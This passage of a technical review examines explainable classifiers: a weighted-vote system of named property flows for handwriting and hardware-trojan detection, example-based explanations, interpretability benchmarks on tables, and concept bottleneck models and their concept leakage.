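Later work by the same group shows how much the results depend on the weights. In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) used the voting scheme to detect malicious circuits hidden in chip designs. They trained 31 classifiers to vote on whether each logic gate belonged to such a circuit, as fewer than one in 150 did. With E_PARS weights, only 1.7% of the gates the system flagged were malicious. They then weighted the same classifiers by the Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure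 that uses all four counts, and tuned the threshold for flagging a gate. Precision rose to 78.1%, but the share of malicious gates found fell from 88.9% to 34.7%. They now call E_PARS a weighting heuristic and prefer the Matthews coefficient for judging individual classifiers.

### A letter S under three sets of weights

The main example in the 2024 paper is a handwritten capital S from the EMNIST test set. All eleven classifiers are support vector machines. Their votes are the same in every column below, and only the weights change:

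| Flow | Vote | Recall | Accuracy | E_PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke | S | 0.923 | 0.996 | 0.834 |
| Corner | S | 0.509 | 0.979 | 0.251 |
| Line | S | 0.495 | 0.979 | 0.240 |
| Endpoint | S | 0.496 | 0.978 | 0.227 |
| Unexplained | S | 0.924 | 0.996 | 0.839 |
| Enclosed region | 1 | 1.000 | 0.362 | 0.004 |
| Circle | 1 | 0.995 | 0.842 | 0.083 |
| Ellipse-circle | 1 | 0.995 | 0.844 | 0.085 |
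| Crossing | 1 | 0.985 | 0.735 | 0.039 |
| Convex hull | E | 0.260 | 0.977 | 0.107 |
| Ellipse | n | 0.108 | 0.977 | 0.041 |

With recall as the weight, the system gets the letter wrong:

- W(1) = 1.000 + 0.995 + 0.995 + 0.985 = 3.975
- W(S) = 0.923 + 0.509 + 0.495 + 0.496 + 0.924 = 3.347
- W(E) = 0.260 and W(n) = 0.108, so the total is 7.690
- C(1) = 3.975 / 7.690 = 51.7%
- C(S) = 3.347 / 7.690 = 43.5%

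An unweighted count would have given the right answer, since S has five votes and 1 has four. Weighting the votes by recall gave the wrong answer because it assigned nearly full weight to four flows that label far too many characters as 1. Even the best of the four, the circle and ellipse-circle flows, are right in only about 12% of their votes for 1.

The overlap between the transforms also contributed to the mistake. The circle and ellipse-circle flows detect much the same shape and have almost the same training record, but each votes separately. Without the ellipse-circle flow, S would have won under recall as well, by 50.0% to 44.5%.

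With accuracy as the weight, S wins by 51.0% to 28.8%. E_PARS makes the result much clearer:

- W(S) = 0.834 + 0.251 + 0.240 + 0.227 + 0.839 = 2.391
- W(1) = 0.004 + 0.083 + 0.085 + 0.039 = 0.211
- W(E) = 0.107 and W(n) = 0.041, so the total before rounding is 2.749
- C(S) = 2.391 / 2.749 = 86.98%, which the paper gives as 86.9%
- Ex(S) = (2.391 − 0.839) / 2.391 = 64.9%

The program then turns the votes into a sentence. It labels confidence below 25% as low, from 25% to 75% as medium and above 75% as high. For this image, the user reads "Confidence is high for interpreting this character as an S", followed by the reason, "due to the stroke, corner, endpoint, and line properties". The two percentages appear beside the sentence.

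The user also gets a sentence for each class that lost. The convex hull accounts for E's 3.9%, and the ellipse accounts for n's 1.5%. Confusing an S with an E is understandable because their convex hulls can have much the same outline.

### What the sentence justifies

The sentence accurately reports the vote, since the four classifiers it names did vote for S, and each received only its own transformed image. Anyone with the table of weights can also calculate exactly what would happen without any one of the votes, which a heat map drawn after the decision does not guarantee.

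The sentence can also reveal a fault in the system. Under recall, it lists the enclosed region, circle, ellipse-circle and crossing properties as the reasons for reading the image as a 1. A properly written 1 has none of these, so a reader would see at once that something was wrong, and a developer would know which four flows to examine.

A second problem with that sentence is that it uses the same words whether a classifier responded to a property or to its absence. "Due to the enclosed region" sounds as if the system had found an enclosed region, when it probably voted as it did because it had found none. The sentence also lists corners among the reasons for recognising an S, although a smoothly written S has no corners. The user cannot tell whether the corner detector marked the ends of the stroke, a sharp bend, or nothing.

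Even when a property is clearly present, the sentence doesn't include its value, such as how many endpoints the S has or where they are. In the talk's example of a digit 4, the reason is "the stroke, endpoint, convex hull, and corner properties", and three of those four also appear in the reason for the S. Because the lists for two such different characters are so similar, the user learns little about why this one is an S. A person could check a reason such as "Two endpoints, one at the upper right and one at the lower left, and no loop" against the image.

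Describing such details in words would require a few counts and a readable rule, but these could not tell half of the ideal digits apart. The system instead passes whole drawings to its classifiers, which return only a class.

The stroke flow is the extreme case because a skeleton loses little besides pen thickness. It recognises S almost as well as the classifier that uses the original image (0.834 against 0.839), and it supplies more than half of the named weight behind the S. The explanation "due to the stroke property" is therefore hardly more informative than "because of its shape".

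The sentence also omits the largest vote, which came from the unexplained flow. The only sign of that vote is the explainability score of 64.9%. A user who reads the sentence but not the score would think the decision was based only on the four named properties.

### A score that depends on labels

The explainability score depends on which flows the developers decide in advance to count as explained. They set X to 1 for the stroke flow because it has a name. If they set it to 0, on the grounds that its classifier is as opaque as the one for the original image, the score for the S would fall from 64.9% to 30.0%. A value of 0.5 would give 47.5%. The votes and the sentence would be the same in all three cases.

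The same group has used a graded X elsewhere. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2024), in *An AI Architecture with the Capability to Classify and Explain Hardware Trojans*, describe each connection in a chip by five numbers, such as its distance from the nearest output. They train one classifier for each of the 31 possible combinations of these numbers. A classifier that uses m of the n numbers gets

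X = 1 − (m − 1) / (n − 1)

With n = 5, a classifier that uses one number gets an X of 1, one that uses three gets 0.5, and one that uses all five gets 0. The reasoning is that a user can understand a warning that comes from a single number, whereas a classifier that uses all five is opaque. In one example, the system correctly identified a malicious circuit with 99.6% confidence but an explainability score of only 41.1%, because 14 of the 15 combinations in the explanation had three or more numbers. The system had already left out every vote with a weight below 0.05 so the user would not have to read all 31.

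If the developers applied this reasoning to handwriting, the stroke flow would get a low X. Its classifier takes as input a whole image with as many pixels as the original. The 2024 system for characters gives it the highest possible value.

The explainability score is also unrelated to whether the answer is right. Under recall, the wrong answer "1" scored 100% because only named flows had voted for it, while the correct answer, S, scored 72.4%. Among the three worked examples for chips, the winning decision with the highest score, 47.2%, was also wrong.

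The explainability score also doesn't show whether the named properties decided the result. Suppose the named flows give a weight of 0.7 to 5 and 0.6 to S, and the unexplained flow then adds 0.5 to S. S wins by 1.1 to 0.7 with an explainability score of 55%, although 5 had more weight from the named properties. Recounting without the unexplained vote would reveal this. For the real S, the recount still puts S well ahead with 81.3%, so the named flows alone would have given the same answer. This supports the explanation more strongly than the 64.9% explainability score does, and the system could easily report it.

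Under Whitten and colleagues' formula, a system that has only named flows always scores 100% for explainability, so adding an unexplained flow can lower the score but never raise it. They write in their conclusion that unexplained flows increased both the system's accuracy and its explainability, but the formula rules out the increase in explainability.

### A digit 4 and the system's past mistakes

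The version in the 2025 talk tells the user how often the system has made mistakes before. The Case Western Reserve University example is a handwritten 4 from MNIST:

| Class | Flows that voted for it | Weight | Confidence | Explainability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | stroke, endpoint, convex hull, corner, unexplained | 4.337 | 87.0% | 76.9% |
| 9 | line | 0.496 | 9.96% | 100% |
| 0 | circle, crossing, ellipse, ellipse-circle, enclosed region | 0.151 | 3.03% | 100% |

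An unweighted vote would have been a tie, with five votes each for 4 and 0. The weights strongly favour 4, because the flows that voted for 0 have very low effectiveness for that digit, 0.069 at best, while the stroke flow and the unexplained flow each have 1.0 for 4. As with the S, the named flows would have been enough, since 4 would still have had 83.8% without the unexplained vote.

The explanation gives the confidence, the four named properties and the explainability score, as before. It then adds the *false discovery rate*, the share of the system's past answers of "4" that were wrong:

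FDR = FP / (FP + TP) = 1 − precision

Past answers of "4" were wrong 1.9% of the time, most often because the digit was a 9 (0.9%) or a 7 (0.3%). The system also reports error rates for the classes that lost the vote. Answers of "9" were wrong 2.6% of the time, most often because the digit was a 4, and answers of "0" were wrong 1.4% of the time, most often because it was an 8.

This addition gives the user a specific check to make, which the list of properties alone does not. For example, someone who learns that the system sometimes reads a 9 as a 4 can check whether the top of the digit is closed.

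The system's confidence is the share of the voting weight behind an answer, not the probability that the answer is right. It reports 87% confidence in this 4, but its answers of "4" have been right 98.1% of the time, so a user who read the 87% as a probability would trust the answer too little.

However, the false discovery rate applies to a whole class of answers, so it is 1.9% for every image that the system reads as a 4, whether ten flows agreed or only four. The error rate among past images read as a 4 with similar confidence would be more useful for deciding which answers to check. The rates for the losing classes are even easier to misread. The 2.6% for 9 comes from images on which 9 won the vote. In this example 9 lost, but a user could take the figure to mean that 9 would almost certainly be right.

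The weights are probably also too high, because the developers calculate them from the same images they used to train the classifiers, and a classifier can do better on its training images than on new ones. An effectiveness of 1.0 means a practically perfect record for a class on those training images. Whitten and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2026 work on chips by calculating E_PARS on a separate validation set.

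The talk compares the voting system with a second method, which explains a decision by showing similar training examples. For a digit that a support vector machine reads as a 4, the program finds the closest training images and weights each one by 1 / (d + 1)², where d is its distance from the new image. In the talk's example, 4s had 92.3% of this weight and 9s had the other 7.7%. According to the talk, this method is more accurate than the vote and gives better explanations, though the similar images do not explain how the classifier behaves. A user can compare the digit with real 4s and 9s without interpreting a phrase such as "the corner property". But the images show only which training examples resemble the new one, and the support vector machine may have separated 4s from 9s by some other feature of the ink.

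## How accurate the voting system is and where it fails

With E_PARS weights, the vote read both the S and the 4 correctly. Over MNIST as a whole, however, the ten named flows make more than twice as many mistakes as a single classifier that works on the original images. The March 2025 talk from Case Western Reserve University gives results for four types of classifier. Each cell shows the accuracy, with the error rate in brackets:

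| Classifier in every flow | Unexplained flow alone | Ten named flows | All eleven flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 98.3% (1.7%) | 96.2% (3.8%) | 97.9% (2.1%) |
| Support vector machine | 97.9% (2.1%) | 95.4% (4.6%) | 97.3% (2.7%) |
| Convolutional network | 99.4% (0.6%) | 97.3% (2.7%) | 98.7% (1.3%) |
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% (1.1%) | 97.6% (2.4%) | 98.8% (1.2%) |

The convolutional network's error rate rises the most in relative terms, from 0.6% to 2.7%. In a test set of 10,000 digits, that is 270 mistakes instead of 60.

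A better classifier helps less when its input is properties instead of the original image. Replacing the plain network with the convolutional one removes about two thirds of the errors on original images, but less than a third of the errors of the ten named flows. The transforms probably discard details that the convolutional network would have used. However, the gap does not measure the effect of the properties alone, because the property-based system also replaces one classifier with a vote among ten.

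Adding the unexplained flow recovers between two thirds and nine tenths of the lost accuracy, but the eleven flows together are never more accurate than the unexplained flow alone. With ResNet-50, they classify ten fewer images correctly out of 10,000, which could be chance. With the convolutional network, they classify 70 fewer correctly, so on at least 70 images the unexplained flow was right and the other flows outvoted it.

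The ten named flows add explainability. With all eleven flows, the average explainability score was 67.2% for the plain network, 69.9% for ResNet-50, 75.5% for the convolutional network and 76.8% for the support vector machine. If the stroke flow counts as fully explained, named flows therefore supplied roughly two thirds to three quarters of the weight behind a typical decision.

### Letters and the choice of weights

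Letters are much harder. On EMNIST, Whitten and colleagues found in 2024 that ten named flows with support vector machines classified 75.9% of characters correctly, and adding the unexplained flow raised this to 81.0%. With plain neural networks, the figures were 71.7% and 77.4%. Some of the errors have little to do with properties, because EMNIST contains pairs such as 0 and O that any classifier will confuse. The comparison does not include the unexplained flow on its own, so it does not show how much the vote reduces accuracy on letters.

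The weights can matter far more than the eleventh flow. These are the accuracies with plain neural networks under five of the 14 measures that Whitten and colleagues tried:

| Weight of a vote | MNIST, ten flows | MNIST, eleven flows | EMNIST, ten flows | EMNIST, eleven flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E_PARS | 95.5% | 97.6% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| Precision | 94.4% | 97.0% | 70.4% | 76.8% |
| Specificity | 88.1% | 93.7% | 49.2% | 61.5% |
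| Accuracy | 85.6% | 92.6% | 47.7% | 60.0% |
| Recall | 52.4% | 68.0% | 2.5% | 3.4% |

On MNIST, changing the weights from recall to E_PARS raises the accuracy of the ten named flows from 52.4% to 95.5% without retraining the classifiers. On EMNIST, the recall-weighted system is barely more accurate than giving the same answer for every character, which would be right 2.1% of the time. Support vector machines are less sensitive to the choice of weights. Ten of them still reach 85.1% on MNIST and 50.5% on EMNIST with recall weights.

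Eight of the 14 measures give a flow a low weight for a class if most of its votes for that class are wrong. All eight reach at least 69.7% accuracy on EMNIST with the ten neural networks, while none of the other six gets above 49.2%. Specificity is among the weaker six because, with 47 classes, a flow can make more false votes than true ones for a letter and still have a specificity of 98%. The exact formula matters little within the stronger group, where E_PARS beats the simpler product of precision, recall and specificity by at most 0.3 percentage points.

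In these results, each flow cast one full vote. When Whitten and colleagues had the MNIST classifiers output probabilities instead, the accuracy of the ten named flows rose from about 95.5% to 96.1%, and the choice of measure mattered much less. Adding the unexplained flow raised accuracy to 98.0%, still slightly below the 98.3% of the plain network alone.

### Votes from blank drawings

The weights matter so much because several flows often have no features to classify. The enclosed-region flow, for example, receives nearly the same blank drawing for every character without a loop, and it labelled about 66% of the EMNIST training characters "1". Even if it recognised the 17 classes that normally have a loop perfectly, it could only assign one class to all the blank drawings, so its accuracy could not exceed 18/47, or 38%. The crossing flow labelled about 28% of the characters "1" and was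 right about 7% of the time.

"1" is probably chosen because it is the best single guess for a blank drawing. Nearly every 1 gives a blank drawing, whereas a hasty writer may occasionally close a loop in an S or an h, so 1s are slightly more common than any other character among the blank drawings.

The discarded skeleton-fill flow, which classified every MNIST digit as "1", fits the same pattern. Because 1 is the most common digit in the training set, a classifier would also learn to do this if its drawings contained no useful information.

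The default answer is not always "1". For the handwritten 4 in the 2025 talk, five flows voted for 0. If a flow answered "0" for every real 0 and for each of the six digits without a loop, one in seven of its votes for 0 would be right, and its E_PARS would be 1/7 × 4/10 × 1 × 3/9, or about 0.019. The enclosed-region flow's actual weight for 0 was 0.021, so it may well have been answering "0" whenever it found no loop, even though a 0 is itself a loop.

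Blank drawings also tend to occur together, because a character without loops, circles or crossings can leave the circle, ellipse, ellipse-circle, crossing and enclosed-region flows all blank. If these flows share a default answer, they produce up to five votes for it based on the same missing features. E_PARS prevents most of the damage by giving these votes almost no weight. For the 4, the five votes for 0 carried only 3% of the total weight. Only about five of the ten named flows then affect the result.

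A missing loop is useful evidence because it makes 0, 6, 8 and 9 unlikely. A flow that must vote for exactly one class cannot convey this in its vote. With probabilities, it can spread its vote over all the classes without loops, which may partly explain why probabilities raised the accuracy. Letting a flow abstain when its drawing is blank would be simpler, and would keep properties the character lacks out of the explanation.

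### What the accurate flows have in common

The stroke flow finds 92.3% of the capital S's, nearly as many as the unexplained flow (92.4%), because reducing a character to its skeleton removes little besides the thickness of its strokes.

A second letter from the Case Western Reserve University talk allows a wider comparison, because eight of the eleven flows voted for the same class. The letter is a C:

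| Flow | Weight for C | What its drawing keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained | 0.989 | the whole image |
| Stroke | 0.964 | everything except thickness |
| Convex hull | 0.603 | the outer outline, without dents |
| Endpoint | 0.574 | the places where lines stop |
| Corner | 0.369 | the places where a line bends sharply |
| Ellipse-circle | 0.131 | circles and ellipses, if any |
| Circle | 0.114 | circles, if any |
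| Crossing | 0.056 | crossings, if any |

A flow seems to be more accurate when its transform discards less information. This is an inference from the figures for a few letters, since Whitten and colleagues did not measure how much each transform discards. It is consistent with the data-processing inequality, under which a transform can lose information about the class but never add any.

The digit 4 shows that the rule is only approximate. For 4, the endpoint flow had a weight of 0.974, almost as high as the stroke flow's 1.0, although it discards nearly all the ink. An open 4 has four endpoints in a distinctive arrangement, so they provide most of the information needed to recognise it. The same flow does much worse on C, whose two endpoints could also belong to several other letters. A transform can therefore discard a lot without harm if what remains separates that class from the others,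 but few properties do this for many classes.

This is a problem for the explanations. A person could check reasons like "circle" and "crossing" at a glance, but their flows have almost no influence on the C. Of the named flows, the stroke flow has the most influence, but its name conveys the least. If much of the ten flows' accuracy comes from the skeleton, the 95% to 98% on MNIST overstates how well loops, corners and endpoints can identify a digit. Repeating the test without the stroke flow would settle this, but the 2024 paper does not include that experiment.

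The two strongest flows have nearly equal weights, which may also explain why adding the unexplained flow helps so much on EMNIST, even though it captures little that the skeleton lacks. For the S, the corner, line and endpoint flows have a combined weight of 0.718, compared with 0.834 for the stroke flow. If three flows with weights like these voted for the same wrong letter, one more weak vote could be enough to outvote the stroke flow, but not the stroke and unexplained flows together, which have a combined weight of 1.673.

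### Explaining by similar training examples

Whitten concluded in the 2025 talk that the group's other method, which supports a classifier's decision with similar training examples, was better than the vote in both accuracy and explanation. The program stores every training example with its class and origin so it can show the user the closest ones, or neighbours. Closer neighbours have more weight. The *correspondence* is the predicted class's share of the total weight, and it was 92.3% for the handwritten 4.

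The method adapts work by Caruana and colleagues from 1999, which *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) describes. They had a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia, and they searched for similar past patients, counting two patients as similar if they produced similar activity in the network's hidden units. Whitten's version measures the distance between inputs, so it finds examples with similar pixels, whether or not the classifier treats them as similar.

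The original classifier makes the decision without using the neighbours, so adding the explanation does not reduce accuracy. On MNIST, a support vector machine keeps its 97.9% accuracy, compared with 97.3% for the vote of eleven and 95.4% for the ten named flows. However, the system is not explainable by construction. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) lists explanation by example among the post hoc methods.

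Overall correspondence on handwriting was 97.7%, but a high figure would be expected even if the two methods used entirely different features. Nearest-neighbour methods read about 97% of MNIST digits correctly, and two methods that are both right so often must agree on most digits. A low correspondence is more informative. According to the documentation for Case-Explainer, the group's software for the method, a correspondence below 70% is a sign that a prediction may be uncertain or unusual.

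### A harder test with five numbers

The group also tried both methods on hardware trojans, using the five numbers that describe each logic gate instead of an image. In 2024, Whitten and colleagues judged that explanations based on the 31 combinations of these numbers had "only marginal utility". The vote was also wrong in two of their three worked examples.

In 2026, Whitten and colleagues compared the vote with a single classifier of the same type that used all five numbers. The test set had 72 malicious gates and 11,320 harmless ones:

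| System | Malicious gates found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Vote of 31, E_PARS weights | 64 | about 3,700 |
| Vote of 31, Matthews weights and tuned threshold | 25 | about 7 |
| Single classifier, tuned threshold | 50 | 54 |

The first system was 67.7% accurate overall and the single classifier was 99.33% accurate, but a program that called every gate harmless would score 99.37%. False alarms are a more informative measure, and with the first system an engineer would have to inspect almost 60 harmless gates for every malicious one.

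The middle row shows that the weights and the threshold caused much of this failure, but not all. Averaged over all levels of recall, precision was 64% for the single classifier and 39% for the reweighted vote. Whitten and colleagues attribute the remaining weakness to the data, because five numbers offer few meaningful properties and combining them in every possible way does not create new ones. They suggest using ratios instead, such as the number of inputs feeding a gate divided by the gate's distance from an output, which would correspond to an idea engineers already use.

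Similar examples suit this kind of data better. For one malicious gate, the 2024 system found eleven training gates with the same five numbers, all malicious, and listed the chip design and line of code for each, which an engineer can look up. For another malicious gate, which the classifier mislabelled as harmless, the correspondence was only 57.8%, low enough to prompt a second check.

In the third example, the classifier correctly called a gate harmless, but the neighbours wrongly gave 99.6% correspondence for "malicious". The training gate with identical numbers was harmless, as were the two next closest. Ten malicious gates lay further away, and the program multiplied the weight of each by about 263 to compensate for the rarity of trojans. Without this factor, "harmless" would have had 53% of the weight. The correspondence score depends on a choice of weights, as the vote does.

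A high average correspondence can also hide weakness on the malicious gates, which matter most. In the 2026 test it was 96.51% over all gates but only 75.28% on the malicious ones. Dividing the data randomly also helped the results, because it put gates from the same circuits in both the training set and the test set, and many gates have identical numbers. When Whitten and colleagues held back a whole family of circuits for testing, the single classifier found only 4.8% of the malicious gates, and 2.5% of its warnings were right. The closest training examples may be a poor guide to an unfamiliar design.

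Whitten lists practical limits for both methods. The property method takes much more work to build, because someone has to find suitable properties and write a transform for each. It also needs data rich enough to contain those properties. The example method takes longer to produce each explanation because it has to search the training set, which it must also keep in memory.

The claim that similar examples explain better has weaker support than the claim about accuracy. Whitten and colleagues judged the explanations better "on a subjective basis" in the 2024 trojan paper, and they acknowledge in their 2026 paper that they had not tested them in a controlled study with security engineers.

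## The accuracy cost measured in other interpretable models

The voting system loses accuracy on handwriting and on chip designs, but two applications are too few to judge interpretable models in general. Other researchers have compared interpretable and opaque models on tens or hundreds of data sets, most of them tables. The image models most similar to property-based classifiers are concept bottleneck models, in which a neural network learns to detect the named properties. These models often lose little accuracy, but audits published in 2026 found that much of their remaining accuracy does not come from the named properties.

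### Benchmarks on tables

In a table, each row is one case and each column is one variable, such as a patient's age. Many interpretable models for tables are *generalised additive models*, which predict with a sum:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, x₁ to xₙ are the columns, and each f is a curve the program learns from the data. A person can plot each curve separately and see how much an age of 60, for example, adds to the prediction.

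Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common models on 20 tables. They used 68,500 training runs to find good settings for every model. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) breaks down this benchmark. The task was to choose between two classes in half of the tables and to predict a number in the other half. Five of the seven common models were opaque, including random forests and neural networks. The other two, linear models and single decision trees, are easy to read.

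Kruschel and colleagues concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data. Their conclusion applies to the best additive models, which were about as accurate as the opaque ones, so a particular interpretable model may still do worse.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) found a similar pattern in a review of 143 papers with results on 430 data sets. Neither additive models nor neural networks had a consistent advantage on the three most common measures of performance. Networks tended to do better on data sets with more rows or more columns, although their lead narrowed over the years. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 784 inputs, so it is closer to the data sets on which networks did better.

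The largest of these benchmarks, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables but did not include opaque models. For predicting numbers, there was a clear ranking, with a type of additive model and a method that searches for short formulas at the top. No method ranked consistently best at choosing between two classes, and a table's characteristics did not reliably predict which one would do best. A developer who has already extracted loops and endpoints therefore has to try several readable classifiers. The methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

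### Why these results carry over poorly to pixels

The columns of a table are quantities that people chose because they expected them to matter, so someone has already done the extraction step. This is true of a table of loop and endpoint counts, but not of a grid of grey values.

Like logistic regression, an additive model cannot compute even one term of the crossing number from two pixels, despite fitting a curve to each input. Its outputs for (0, 1) and (1, 0) always add up to the same total as its outputs for (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the correct totals are 2 and 0.

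Some additive models also include terms for pairs of columns, and one such term would solve this case. But an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a loop depends on a whole ring of pixels at once. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models in general lose accuracy when the answer depends on many inputs in combination. Decision trees often beat neural networks on tabular data, but they do worse than neural networks on very large data sets whose features are poorly defined.

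An additive model of pixels would also explain little, however accurate it was, because its curves would show only how much the darkness of each pixel adds to the score for a 4. The benchmarks therefore support the same limited conclusion as Rudin's argument, that a readable model is often good enough once the properties have been extracted. They do not measure how much accuracy is lost in extracting them.

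### Concept bottleneck models

In the original design of a concept bottleneck model, people choose the properties, which this literature calls concepts, and label training images with them. The network then learns to detect the concepts from these examples. The model has two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is a list of concept scores, usually between 0 and 1, and ŷ is the predicted class. The second stage, f, takes only the scores as input, not the image, and is often a weighted sum of them.

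Koh and colleagues introduced the name in 2020. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, trace the idea back to systems from 2009 that recognised objects by first predicting their attributes. Developers can train the two stages in three ways:

- **Independent training.** The first stage learns to predict the concept labels, and the second learns to predict the class from the true labels.
- **Sequential training.** The first stage learns the concepts, and the second then learns from the scores that the first stage produces.
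- **Joint training.** Both stages learn together, by minimising the class error plus λ times the concept error.

In joint training, λ sets how much weight the concepts get. If it is small, the network can distort a concept to improve its class predictions. Independent training avoids this, but its second stage learns from perfect concept labels and may perform poorly on the imperfect concept scores it receives in use.

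The design also lets users correct scores by hand. If a model misses the loop of a 6 and gives "loop" a score of 0.1, a user can change the score to 1, and the second stage then recalculates the class. This is like dragging a wrongly sorted pen stroke to its proper place in the clock-drawing test. The correction works only if the second stage has learned to use the score as a measure of whether a loop is present.

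### Concepts that resemble pen strokes

Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, so some systems learn concepts without such labels. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, BotCL, and tested it on MNIST with 20 concepts. The only labels it received were the digits' classes. For each concept, it learned where in the image to look and produced a score for whether the concept was present. A weighted sum of the 20 scores then determined the digit.

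The program is also trained to redraw the digit from the 20 scores alone, which discourages it from ignoring parts of the image. Other training goals are to keep each score close to 0 or 1, make each concept look similar across images, and make different concepts cover different parts of the image.

Some of the resulting concepts resemble strokes. The digits 0 and 9 shared three of the most common concepts and differed by a concept at the lower end of the 9's vertical stroke. When Wang and colleagues set this concept to zero, the program redrew the 9 as something like a 0. Another concept seemed to respond to the missing part of a circle in a 7. Without it, the redrawn 7 gained a circle and looked more like a 9.

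BotCL classified 98.3% of the digits correctly, compared with 98.8% for an ordinary convolutional network. This is about 50 more mistakes on 10,000 images, a much smaller loss than with the voting system's ten named flows. But a person has to name BotCL's concepts by looking at example images, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts do not match human intuition. BotCL learned whichever 20 concepts suited the task, whereas people chose the voting system's properties in advance.

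### The price of named signs of pain in sheep

In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) measured more directly how much accuracy models lose by using fixed, named concepts. Veterinary experts can recognise pain in a sheep's face from signs such as rotated ears or partly closed eyes. The researchers trained several models to sort 484 photographs of sheep into no pain, moderate pain and severe pain. All the models used the same type of image network, the same training procedure and the same division of the photographs into five groups for testing.

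They report *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement with the correct labels beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa matters because 334 of the 484 sheep had no pain. A program that always answered "no pain" would be 69% accurate but have a κ of 0.

| Model | κ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Image network with no explanation | 0.609 | 83.1% |
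| Image network that also consults descriptions of the signs | 0.578 | 81.4% |
| Concept bottleneck with eight named signs | 0.524 | 80.4% |

The bottleneck's κ is 0.085 lower than that of the network with no explanation, and its accuracy is 2.7 percentage points lower, a difference of about 13 photographs. The difference could be due to chance, since the standard deviations of κ across the five groups were between 0.046 and 0.084. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that any single difference is significant.

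The middle model is more accurate than the bottleneck, but the reasons it gives have little effect on its predictions. It compares each part of the face with clinical phrases and produces a sentence that names the relevant signs. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed one phrase at a time, the score of the predicted class changed by about 0.0001, while the scores themselves were between about 1 and 10. The phrase with the most influence agreed with the predicted pain level in only 28 of 86 face regions. The model kept a direct path from the image to the decision, so it could classify the image without the phrases.

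The bottleneck has no such path, but its reasons can still be invalid. Training it without labels for the individual signs left κ unchanged but reduced the share of signs it identified correctly from 80.1% to 10.9%. The eight scores still encoded the pain level, but they no longer represented the signs they were named after.

The 80.1% is lower than the 86.9% that a program would get by always naming the most common state of each ear, eye and nose. The gap arises because the bottleneck also predicted the rare states that indicate pain, often wrongly. It did recognise 52.5% of the rotated ears, although only 9.1% of all ears were rotated. It learned almost nothing useful about the nose, partly because the clearest nose sign of pain appeared only once in the collection.

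### How a score can leak the class

In the version without sign labels, the scores conveyed the pain level without conveying the signs. This is an extreme case of *leakage*, in which information about the class passes through a concept's value without being part of the concept's meaning. It can happen even when every concept prediction is correct. Suppose a model has a single concept, "loop", and has to distinguish four equally common digits:

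| Digit | Loop present? | Loop score | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0.95 | 1 |
| 6 | yes | 0.85 | 1 |
| 9 | yes | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | no | 0.05 | 0 |

Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is 100%. The second stage can identify the 1 from the rounded scores but cannot distinguish 0, 6 and 9, so its best possible accuracy is 2/4. It can identify all four digits from the exact scores. The additional accuracy comes from the differences between 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75, which are unrelated to whether the digit has a loop.

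Leakage also makes manual corrections unreliable. If the second stage places its boundaries halfway between these scores, it answers 0 above 0.90, 6 from 0.80 to 0.90, 9 from 0.40 to 0.80, and 1 below 0.40. Suppose a 9 with a faint loop gets a score of 0.30, so the model classifies it as a 1. A user sees the loop and raises the loop score to 1.00. The correction is right, but the model then answers 0 because its second stage has learned to treat scores above 0.90 as indicating a 0, not just the presence of a loop.

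*Emerging Evolutionary Concepts* (ALHachem, 2025), a master's thesis from Turin, probably contains a real example on MNIST. It used fixed procedures to label each digit for loops, curves, and vertical, horizontal and diagonal lines. The curve detector gave nearly every image the maximum score, so no image received the curve label. A classifier that used only the yes-or-no labels got 31.4% of digits right. A jointly trained bottleneck with a score for each of the same five concepts got 97.8% right.

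ALHachem takes the 97.8% as evidence that the concepts contain enough information to recognise digits. Leakage is a more likely explanation, because accuracy was 66 points lower when digits were classified from the labels themselves. The two results come from different types of classifier, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The thesis also reports a concept accuracy of 48.6%, which is hard to interpret. It probably isn't the percentage of labels matched, since answering "absent" every time would match about 81% of them.

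ALHachem set the threshold for loops so that exactly a quarter of the images would be labelled as having one. About 40% of MNIST digits are a 0, 6, 8 or 9, so many real loops must have gone unlabelled. The label identifies the images with the strongest response from the loop detector, which differs from the ordinary meaning of "has a loop".

The thesis then refined each concept by dividing the images with that label into groups for which the network had produced similar internal numbers. An evolutionary search chose how many groups to make, and its best solution had seven for loops, nine for vertical lines, six for horizontal lines and eight for diagonal lines. Using these 30 groups as yes-or-no features raised the accuracy from 31.4% to 64.3%, compared with 91.2% for a classifier on raw pixels.

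The refined features are less readable than the thesis suggests. A user cannot tell from a name such as "loop, group 2" what the loops in that group have in common. The network had learned its internal numbers partly from the digit labels, so the groups may separate 0s from 6s directly rather than by the shape of their loops. If so, some of the gain to 64.3% is leakage as well.

### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

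Most research on concept bottleneck models uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with labels for attributes such as wing colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (October 2026), Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues investigated how much of the models' accuracy the concepts could explain.

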